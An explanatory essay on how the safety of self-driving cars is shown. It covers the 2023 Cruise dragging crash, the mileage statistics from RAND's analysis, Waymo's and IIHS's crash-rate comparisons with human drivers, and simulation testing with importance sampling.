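Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until one dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultants Exponent to investigate, and released their reports with parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing a street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car had just begun to brake when it hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again and travelled about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

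The car was manoeuvring to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise had programmed it to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a less serious collision at the side. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended. But the map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the car drove on to find a place to stop. It stopped when one wheel had turned noticeably more or less than the others.

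Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash, so a search for the kind of malfunctions ISO 26262 covers would have missed the problem. Cruise had considered a head-on collision with a pedestrian and specified a suitable response. The software misidentified the collision and applied the response for a different type, so adding more collision types to the list would not have fixed the problem.

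Other requirements do seem to have been missing. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) highlights Exponent's observation that the software predicted intersecting paths for the Nissan and the woman but treated each as a hazard only to the Cruise car, without considering that they might hit each other. Exponent doubted that the Cruise car could have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman cites another of Exponent's calculations to argue that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented the impact. He agrees with Exponent's conclusion that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating it.

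Cruise employees called the chain of events an "insane hypothetical", among other things. Koopman argues that developers should not choose which scenarios to analyse by their own sense of what is reasonable. This seems right, because the bizarre sequence was made up of familiar problems: cars hit pedestrians, people end up under vehicles, and maps contain mistakes. An analyst who simply asked when pulling over could hurt someone would not have needed to imagine the Nissan.

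### Rules that resist writing down

Some requirements are hard to write even though every driver knows the situation. In most places a police officer's directions override the traffic lights. To obey them, a car has to recognise the officer, tell whether a gesture is meant for its lane, and work out what the gesture means. Manuals define a few signals, but officers also nod, point, and wave a torch while talking to somebody else. If the car obeys anyone who waves, a prankster can send it into a junction, but if it obeys only people in uniform, it will ignore a passer-by directing traffic around a crash before the police arrive.

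Informal driving customs aren't set out in any manual. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone else go first, although the Highway Code tells them to flash only to show that they are there. In other countries, a flash can mean that the driver intends to go first. In Pittsburgh, drivers waiting to turn left commonly go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light changes, and the oncoming drivers let them. An automated car would break the law by turning this way, but it may hit somebody if it doesn't expect other drivers to do so. Shinde and colleagues want developers to measure how well people nearby can anticipate what an automated car will do, and a car that ignored local customs could score badly even if it obeyed every rule. Patel and colleagues note that developers have to keep adjusting the specification as they learn how customs vary between cultures.

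Written laws are easier, because a developer can store them by location. A car can look up whether it may turn right at a red light, which is legal in most of the United States but in New York City only where a sign allows it. The wording of the laws is harder to program. California requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to "exercise all due care" and to slow down or take other action as necessary. Before the crash, the Cruise car sped up while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman thinks this may have broken the law. The prediction was correct, so the dispute is about what "due care" requires, which the developer has to settle before anyone can test for it.

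### Can caution cover the cases nobody listed?

One argument is that it is unfair to demand a full list from a machine, because human drivers have no complete specification either. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour and never sees how they handle a flood, a riot or a runaway horse. On this view, the developer should instead give the car a general rule of caution, which is to slow down when something is strange, keep away from it and stop if necessary.

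The reply is right that completeness cannot be the test, since no driver would pass it. But the examiner knows that the candidate has spent at least sixteen or seventeen years among people, animals and falling objects, and knows roughly what that teaches. Tech Brew judged in February 2026 that a teenager with a new licence still handled rare events better than driverless vehicles did. Even if a later system matched the teenager, its developer would have to supply evidence of an ability that the examiner assumes in a human candidate.

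General caution did some good in the Cruise crash. The car stopped tracking the woman as a pedestrian but still braked because something was in the road ahead. Later, the check on wheel rotation cut the dragging short, and such a check can work even if its designers never considered a trapped person. Rules like these can cover thousands of cases that nobody has described. But the car pulled over because its software had wrongly identified a side impact, and nothing made it wait. A fallback triggered by the software's own uncertainty gives no protection when the software makes an error with high confidence.

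One remedy, recommended by Koopman, is for the car to wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision. Cruise's remote staff had connected within five seconds, while the car was still moving. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman later called remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of such cases, but said that the industry had to get serious about how well it works. A Level 5 car would also drive on mountain roads with no phone signal, so its safety case could not depend on reaching remote staff.

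Cruise chose a simpler remedy when it recalled 950 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise told the regulator the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October if it had been running the new software. Although staying in place was right on that street, it is not right everywhere.

On a motorway, a car that stops in a live lane endangers the traffic behind it. According to Exponent, most drivers respond to an obvious danger straight ahead within 1.5 seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) covers 45 metres. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 56 metres, for a total of about 101 metres. On a wet road that allows only half that braking, the total is about 158 metres. A driver coming round a bend or over the top of a hill may not see the stopped car from that far away. A self-driving car that needs to stop should therefore reach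 the shoulder or the next exit first if it can, unless a person is underneath it.

Many tunnels have no shoulder. A stationary car can block the way out for the people behind it and the way in for a fire engine. If the tunnel ahead is clear, it is usually better to drive out slowly than to stop. Driving the last 2 kilometres of a tunnel at 30 km/h takes four minutes, so the backup system would have to sense the road and steer for that long after the main one failed, without satellite positioning. If there is smoke ahead, the car should stop well short of it and let its passengers out.

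On a level crossing, where a road crosses a railway, stopping can be the most dangerous choice. A train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 556 metres to stop. A car should not enter the crossing until there is room for it on the far side, and if something goes wrong on the tracks it should keep moving, even if that means breaking through a barrier. If another vehicle bumps the car from behind and pushes it onto the rails, a rule to remain stationary after a collision would leave it in front of the train.

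A cautious fallback therefore needs its own list of the places and circumstances in which the car must not stop and those in which it must not move. The best argument for this approach is that the list should be much shorter than a list of everything strange that can happen on a road. Railways, tunnels and motorway shoulders also appear on maps, so the car need not recognise them from its cameras alone. This depends on the map being right, and it was wrong on the night of the Cruise crash.

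## Counting the miles needed and the miles driven

The most direct way to test a self-driving car is to drive it a long way on public roads and count the injuries and deaths, because it will meet situations there that nobody thought to list. This test doesn't require anyone to understand how the car works or agree on a set of scenarios. But deaths are so rare per mile that the car must be driven an enormous distance.

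### From a death rate to a distance

Suppose that F is the probability of a death in any one mile, and that it is the same for every mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, a developer has to drive so far that a car with a rate of F would have only a 1 − C chance of getting there without a death:

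(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is below that would take 275 million miles without a death. The American rate in 2025 was 1.10, so the distance has hardly changed. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 422 million miles, while the 50% that carmakers sometimes accept for components would take only 64 million. When the death rate per mile, F, is very small, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence is n ≈ 3 / F, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − F) is close to −F.

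Cars that are safer than human drivers often fail the test. By design, a car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. But a car twice as safe has only a 22% chance, and even one ten times as safe will fail about one time in four. The test can continue after a death, but the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two.

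Passing the test shows only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Estimating its death rate takes many more miles. If a fleet has x deaths, the 95% margin of error on that count is about 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which would take a fleet 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

A developer may instead want to show that the car is better than human drivers. If H is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

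n = λ × (z / (H − λ))²

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a car that is 20% safer, λ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n is about 5 billion miles. People often quote that figure, but a car that really was 20% safer would have only a 50% chance of passing after 5 billion miles. The formula places the expected result exactly on the pass mark, so bad luck fails the car half the time. To raise its chance of passing (the statistical power) to 80%, Kalra and Paddock add 0.842 to z, and the distance becomes 11.3 billion miles. For a car only 5% safer, it is 215 billion.

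The same formulas give much shorter distances for more common events:

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
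| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock consider even these distances optimistic, because the calculations treat the human rate as known exactly. They also point out that fewer miles would be enough to support a weaker claim. If regulators required only evidence that the car was no more than 20% worse than human drivers, and it was in fact 20% better, the gap to detect would double and the distance would fall by three quarters, to about 2.8 billion miles.

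In 2016 RAND imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. It would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Waymo's taxis drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, roughly nine times the rate of RAND's imagined fleet. At Waymo's pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months and 11.3 billion would take 56 years.

### The same argument in 1993

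Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had made this argument about aircraft software more than twenty years earlier, in a 1993 paper on why nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. To test against aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a single unit would have to run for 114,000 years, and 10,000 units running side by side would need more than 11 years.

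Butler and Finelli also considered a popular workaround, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote. The combined failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but showing that they do would itself take an infeasible amount of testing. A car developer who multiplies the failure rates of a camera and a laser sensor has the same problem.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London argued that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A fleet that had driven 275 million miles without a death would thus have roughly even odds of driving the next 275 million without one. A stronger claim needs prior confidence from another source, such as a proof or the quality of the design.

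Safety is easier to prove for cars than for aircraft, because the death rate of human drivers is a much looser limit than the one used in aviation. A taxi company can therefore reach the 275 million miles needed.

### Counting only the miles in snow

These distances are for the average over all roads and weather, and a good average can hide a car that is dangerous in snow. Suppose that snow makes up 1% of ordinary driving. A developer who wanted 275 million miles in snow, and collected them simply by letting the fleet drive, would need

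275 million / 0.01 = 27.5 billion miles

which is about 135 years of driving at Waymo's recent pace. Seen the other way round, a fleet that has driven 275 million ordinary miles has driven only 2.75 million in snow. If nobody died in them, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the death rate in snow is below 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the national average. Narrower conditions multiply the distance again. If a tenth of the snow miles are on unlit country roads, collecting 275 million of those takes 275 billion miles in all.

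If the developer sent the cars to where the snow is, the 27.5 billion miles would shrink to 275 million, but RAND's hypothetical fleet would still need 50 winters with three months of snow each. Fewer miles would be needed if a higher death rate were allowed in snow. The human death rate per mile in snow is unknown, but it is presumably higher than in other conditions. If it were 2 per 100 million miles, 150 million snow miles would be enough to show that the cars match it.

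Relaxing the safety limit for the 1% of driving done in snow would reduce the test miles needed, but people who live where it snows would bear most of any extra risk. A limit of 10 deaths per 100 million snow miles would need only 30 million snow miles, or 3 billion miles of ordinary driving. However, a car that only just met that limit could be several times as dangerous as a human driver on a snowy road.

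### Why counting takeovers does not help

Developers have long looked for something more frequent than deaths to count. During testing, a human supervisor usually sits in the driver's seat and takes over when the car seems about to make a mistake. Engineers call this a disengagement. Because disengagements happen far more often than crashes, developers may be tempted to extrapolate a death rate from the number of miles between disengagements.

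Suppose a company drives a million test miles and its supervisors take over more than 100 times. The engineers replay each case in simulation and find that one would have ended in a crash. If one crash in 500 is fatal, the car would cause a death every 500 million miles, making it about five times better than human drivers. But the simulation may have missed four other crashes, and one in 100 of this car's crashes may be fatal. The car would then cause a death every 20 million miles, making it more than four times worse than human drivers. The company can't tell which estimate is more accurate, because it has data on only one simulated crash and no deaths.

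The number of takeovers depends on the supervisors as well as the car. A nervous supervisor takes over at a double-parked van where a more confident one would wait to see what happens. A company can also lower its takeover rate by testing on wide suburban roads. If investors or regulators start comparing companies by this rate, supervisors will have a reason to wait a little longer before taking over, which could make testing more dangerous.

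Takeovers help engineers find faults, but they do not give a failure rate. Even an honest count of them would be a poor guide to deaths, because common mistakes and fatal ones may have different causes. Engineers can halve a car's takeovers by fixing its hesitation at roundabouts, yet leave in place a fault that could make it misread a person pushing a bicycle. Supervisors can also act only on dangers they notice. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, and the supervisor, who had been looking at a phone, reacted too late.

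### What Waymo counts

Waymo now has enough driverless miles to compare its cars with human drivers directly. It counts rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. Its total was 170.7 million by the end of 2025 and 220.6 million in March 2026. By the end of June, the latest date covered, it had reached 271.3 million across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

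Reporters covered that update in late September. Dow (2026), in *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles*, took the headline from the company's estimate. The 841 is the number of crashes that injured someone, not the number of people injured. It is the difference between the about 183 injury crashes that Waymo's cars had and the about 1,024 that Waymo calculates human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its reliability depends mostly on how Waymo arrived at the 1,024.

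To count its own crashes, Waymo uses the reports that NHTSA requires from companies running automated vehicles. It includes every crash in which something touched a Waymo that was driving or stopped in traffic, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and traffic counts from the same counties. It excludes freeways, because its cars have driven few miles on them, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. This weighting matters because crash rates are usually higher in dense districts.

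When Waymo compares its fleet with human drivers, it counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A taxi fleet's record resembles that of a single driver, because the fleet's mileage does not include the miles driven by the cars it collides with. Comparing the fleet's crash rate with crashes per mile on all roads would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is, since the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

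NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag goes off.

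In June 2025 Waymo (2025) stopped displaying its comparison of all police-reported crashes, though the figures can still be downloaded. It wanted to focus on more severe outcomes and cited a systematic problem with California police reports. Human and automated records differ most in which minor crashes they include, which supports the decision, although dropping a measure invites suspicion.

The next table gives the figures to June 2026. The expected numbers for the first three rows come from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

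| Crashes over 271 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| With an airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| With any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injuring someone, with a pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injuring someone, with a cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injuring someone, with a motorcyclist involved | 43 | 8 | −82% |

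The figures for pedestrians and cyclists show that Waymo's cars have not become safer for passengers by putting people outside the car at greater risk, a trade-off that an overall average could hide. The improvement is smallest in rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with an injury, against an expected 169. They make up almost half of its injury crashes, and in most of them the other driver probably hit the Waymo.

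### How strong is a count of three?

Three is a small number, and a reader may wonder how much of the 95% is luck. Statisticians treat rare, unconnected events with the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing exactly k events when the long-run average is μ is

e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

The figures for March 2026 make a convenient example. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 47 fewer in number, which implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. The upper end of a 95% interval is the average so high that 3 or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

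e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025, which gives μ ≈ 8.8

At the lower end, μ is about 0.6, and 3 or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. So the true average for those miles is plausibly between 0.6 and 8.8 crashes, compared with an expected 50, which is a reduction of 82% to 99%. By June there were still 3 crashes, but the expected number had risen to 58, so the interval for the reduction narrowed to between 85% and 99%.

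Chance could explain the March result only if the human benchmark were more than five times too high. An error that large is possible, but it is hard to see where it would come from. The count of 3 could still rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify these injuries and leaves out cases whose reports it has not yet obtained.

Waymo needed far fewer miles than RAND's tables might suggest because its improvement over human drivers is so large. RAND calculated the distance needed to show a 20% improvement, and showing an 80% improvement takes only a small fraction of that.

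### A check by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a human was driving. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even with the doubtful cases included. Some of the rest were very slight bumps that an ordinary driver would have ignored.

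Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

The 81% reduction from IIHS is almost the same as Waymo's own 82%, although the methods differ. IIHS puts the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, against Waymo's 3.77, partly because it does not correct for unreported crashes and covers whole urban areas, not just the districts where the taxis work. It also counts fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars, 0.28 per million miles against Waymo's 0.67, because it leaves out minor complaints of pain. Both rates used to calculate a reduction should therefore come from the same study,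 since mixing the two sources would give a meaningless result.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher in the paper and 4% higher in IIHS's public summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure comes from 2 crashes in 555,000 miles. A Poisson interval for 2 events runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true rate there could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

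Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the weak San Francisco result might reflect inconsistent police reporting. It may also reflect the area IIHS used, because Waymo drove mainly in the city, while the human figures cover Oakland and the surrounding region, where traffic is presumably easier. Both effects would make Waymo look worse than it is. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complained that crash data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every description by hand cannot continue as fleets grow.

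The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that a driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt, so its crashes cause fewer injuries. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and 81% of their crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone on board. If the empty cars had injured people as often as the occupied ones, Waymo's injury rate would have been nearly 40% higher, and the reduction in that rate would have been about 74% instead of 81%. The effect may persist, because *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. Waymo makes the good point that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have also fallen by 82%.

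Streetsblog USA complained more broadly that the human standard is far too low. Teoh and colleagues accept that having a lower crash rate than the average driver does not make a car "safe". They think it is equally legitimate to compare the car with how well a person could drive, though this comparison cannot be made from crash rates.

### Why 275 million miles did not settle it

Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week in mid-2026, so it must have passed 275 million miles early in July. That distance alone does not meet RAND's test, which requires driving it without a death.

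Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the others died. Boing Boing (2025) reported that in September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of another empty Waymo, and a second vehicle then hit and killed him. Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes a fatal crash in Dallas in August 2026, in which a car hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. The June figures don't include that crash, which happened later and outside the five cities they cover.

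There may have been other fatal crashes, since nobody seems to publish a complete list. But Waymo's figures to June imply only three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report is still missing.

Other drivers appear to have caused the crashes that led to these deaths, which fits the general pattern described in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 of the company's more serious crashes. RAND's figure of 1.09 also includes people who died because of somebody else's driving, so an analyst who excluded deaths caused by other drivers from Waymo's record would have to make the same exclusion in the human record. If that halved the human rate, the required distance would double to 550 million miles.

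Two deaths in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, lower than the human rate. But the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so the true rate could be less than a tenth of the human rate or more than twice as high. At the human rate, the same distance would produce about three deaths on average, and two or fewer more than 40% of the time.

A better matched comparison is somewhat more favourable to Waymo. RAND's rate divides deaths by the miles of all the vehicles on the road, but a taxi fleet's record includes every fatal crash it is involved in, even when other vehicles are involved too. The IIHS paper provides a human rate that counts crashes the same way. Human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and would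 have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This hints at a real improvement but just misses the usual 5% threshold, and a third fatal crash would raise the figure to 15%. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it does not yet have enough miles to detect a significant difference.

The injury figures give some reason to expect fewer deaths. Speeding, drink and distraction contribute to many fatal crashes, and Waymo designed its system to avoid all three. But deaths may not fall by the same 82% as injuries. A system that almost never has a minor collision could still have a rare fault that kills, and the fault might not show up in the injury count beforehand. For example, nobody could have learned from Cruise's ordinary crash rate that its car could drag a person along a street.

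### What the miles leave out

RAND's formula assumes a single system with a constant failure rate, but Waymo has changed its software and hardware many times, and its figures pool all the versions. The company says smaller groups would make the statistics weaker, and the arithmetic supports this. If a new version came out every month and its record started from zero, each version would drive about 17 million miles before being replaced. A month with no deaths would then show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, sixteen times the human rate. Pooling is reasonable if the versions are similar, but someone has to argue that they are. About 37% of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so recent versions at least account for a large share of the record.

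Kalra and Paddock chose the national death rate as their benchmark because they had in mind a car that could drive wherever a human can. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance. Neither Waymo nor IIHS includes freeways, which accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas IIHS studied. Unlit country roads without lane markings are missing too.

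Waymo's 271 million miles include almost no driving in snow. Waymo explains that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the human benchmark includes any. If snow made up 1% of driving, a typical sample of that size would contain about 2.7 million snow miles. Waymo can also suspend its service when roads flood, so the data omit the miles its cars would have driven in those hours.

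The cars also had human help. When a Waymo encounters something it cannot interpret, it can ask a remote assistant for information, and the company credits this help with part of its safe growth. An independent audit found that the arrangement follows good industry practice, but the crash rate reflects the combined performance of the car and the remote staff. The published safety figures do not include how often the cars ask for help, so outsiders cannot estimate what the rate would be without it. A Level 5 car would sometimes be unable to reach such help.

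Waymo approves each new version by other means before release, then uses crash data from the miles driven to check whether its approval process was sound. Kalra and Paddock had argued that test driving could not prove safety before release, because only a large fleet in service can drive enough miles.

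## Testing in simulation and on chosen scenarios

Testers learn very little from most miles on the road, because nothing difficult happens in them. Developers therefore choose difficult situations and recreate them, mostly on computers. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, says in *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) that simulation can cover millions of miles cheaply, endangers nobody, and allows tests that would be too risky or complicated on a real road. However, the developer has to show that the chosen situations represent real driving and that the simulated car behaves as the real one would.

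### From recorded traffic to a test case

In PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, carmakers, suppliers and research institutes developed a test procedure for a system that drives on motorways. The procedure is still a good model. A successor project, VVM, extended the work to city junctions.

Testers start by collecting situations from recorded traffic, crash reports and expert analysis. Recordings contain plenty of ordinary driving but few crashes. Crash reports show where human drivers fail, but a machine may fail in other situations. Experts can add dangers that have never caused a crash, but only the ones they think of.

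The testers then describe each situation at three levels of detail. For a vehicle that cuts in ahead of the car, the descriptions might look like this (the values are invented):

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A vehicle in the next lane moves into the car's lane, just ahead of it |
| Logical | The quantities that vary, their ranges and, if known, how often each value occurs | Car's speed 80–130 km/h; gap 5–60 m; other vehicle 0–40 km/h slower |
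| Concrete | One value for each quantity | 110 km/h; 18 m; 20 km/h slower |

Only a concrete scenario can be run. In this one, the gap closes at 5.6 metres per second, so the car has 3.2 seconds before it hits the other vehicle. If it brakes at once, a gentle 0.9 metres per second squared is enough. With a gap of 8 metres and a speed difference of 40 km/h, it would have to brake at 7.7 metres per second squared at once, and after a delay of half a second no tyre could grip hard enough to prevent a crash. Testers learn little about the software from a crash in that case, so they have to know whether anyone could have avoided it.

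Choosing the values is the hard part. Twenty values for each of the three quantities make 8,000 tests. Adding road grip, lighting and the duration of the lane change, with 20 values each, makes 64 million. Testers can draw values at random, in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, but most of those runs will be easy. They can also have a program search for dangerous cases by repeatedly adjusting the values to reduce the gap between the vehicles. Selma Music of the Japanese supplier Denso presented this kind of search at a 2024 research seminar as a way of finding unknown dangers. *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Mobility*, by Deshmukh, Könighofer and colleagues, records that she listed the choice of which quantities to vary as an open problem. A search also gives no failure rate, because it tests dangerous cases far more often than they occur in traffic.

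In the PEGASUS procedure, testers run most of the concrete scenarios in simulation. They repeat a selection on a track with a real car, which checks both the car and the simulator. They also drive on public roads to look for situations missing from the scenario collection, and add what they find.

These tests measure the risk in each scenario, while an acceptance criterion usually limits the average risk per mile. Betschinske and colleagues call the two "microscopic" and "macroscopic" risk. The link between them is a sum over all scenarios:

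crashes per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

where f is how often a scenario occurs per mile and p is the chance that the car crashes when it does. If sharp cut-ins happen once every 10,000 miles and the car crashes in one of every 10,000, they cause one crash per 100 million miles. If they really happen once every 1,000 miles, they cause ten times as many. Perfect knowledge of p is therefore useless without a decent estimate of f, and f comes from the road. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of reducing road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

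### Making crashes common and correcting for it

Measuring p is slow when crashes are rare, even on a computer. Suppose the chance of a crash in one simulated run is one in a million. After n ordinary runs, the relative error of the estimate (its standard error as a share of the true value) is about

1 / √(np)

For a relative error of 10%, np has to be 100. The tester needs about 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million runs.

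Importance sampling is a way to get the same precision from far fewer runs. The tester makes dangerous events more common than they are in reality, then counts each resulting crash as less than a whole one. Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence of events x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the biased test. The estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ A(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where A is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. The ratio P/q is the weight of the crash. If the vehicle ahead brakes violently in one ordinary run in 10,000 but in half of the biased runs, a crash that follows from it has a weight of 1/5,000.

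In an ideal case, the biased test produces crashes in 10% of runs and they all have the same weight. That weight must be 0.000001 / 0.1, or 1/100,000. In 900 runs the tester expects 90 crashes, so the estimate is 90 × (1/100,000) / 900, which is one in a million, as it should be. The relative error is

√((1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 900)) = 10%

so 900 runs have done the work of 100 million. Real tests save less, because the weights differ from crash to crash and a few heavy ones can dominate the total.

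### What a biased test can miss

The estimate is correct on average only if the biased test has some chance of producing every event that could cause a crash on the road. Suppose the car also fails to stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked lorry, and this causes a crash in four ordinary runs in a million. The true total is then five in a million. If the tester biased the test towards cut-ins and braking and left pedestrians out, the 900 runs will still give an estimate of one in a million with an error of 10%. That error doesn't account for the missing pedestrian because it is calculated only from the runs that took place.

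Including pedestrians only very rarely in the biased test hardly helps. If the test produces the fatal step once in a million runs, the condition is now met and the method is correct on average, but only about one test campaign in 1,100 will contain the event. All the others will give an estimate of roughly one in a million, and that one will give an estimate of more than 4,000 in a million, because its single crash has a weight of 4.

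A common safeguard is to draw some of the runs, perhaps a tenth, from ordinary traffic. No weight can then exceed 10, which prevents the wild overestimate. The pedestrian would still appear only once in about 2.5 million runs, so finding this weakness by chance would take most of the runs that the biased test was meant to avoid. The simulated "ordinary traffic" also contains only the situations its builders included. A reviewer who sees a small error on a biased test should therefore ask how the developer looked for other kinds of failure before choosing the bias.

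### Training the traffic to attack

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used a neural network to choose the bias. Most vehicles in their simulation drive as recorded human drivers do. At each step, software picks the vehicle best placed to cause a crash, and the network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. Because the researchers know this probability, they can calculate the weight of every crash.

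The network was trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, and received a larger reward for making the final estimate more precise. Reinforcement learning normally works poorly on this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. The researchers therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest, which is why the method is called "dense". In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

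The next table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. This is less precise than the worked example above.

| Test | Ordinary runs | Biased runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
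| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the tracks, a Lincoln saloon running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on real tarmac among virtual vehicles. The numbers of ordinary runs for the tracks, such as 25 million, are calculated, not counted from actual drives.

For the short motorway test, the researchers checked the method against about 234 million ordinary simulated runs. Crashes were some 20,000 times more common in the biased test, but after weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from the ordinary runs. A variant in which the network gathered its own training data underestimated the crash rate, which the researchers could detect only by comparing it with the ordinary runs. For a car a hundred times safer, the same comparison would take about 19 billion runs.

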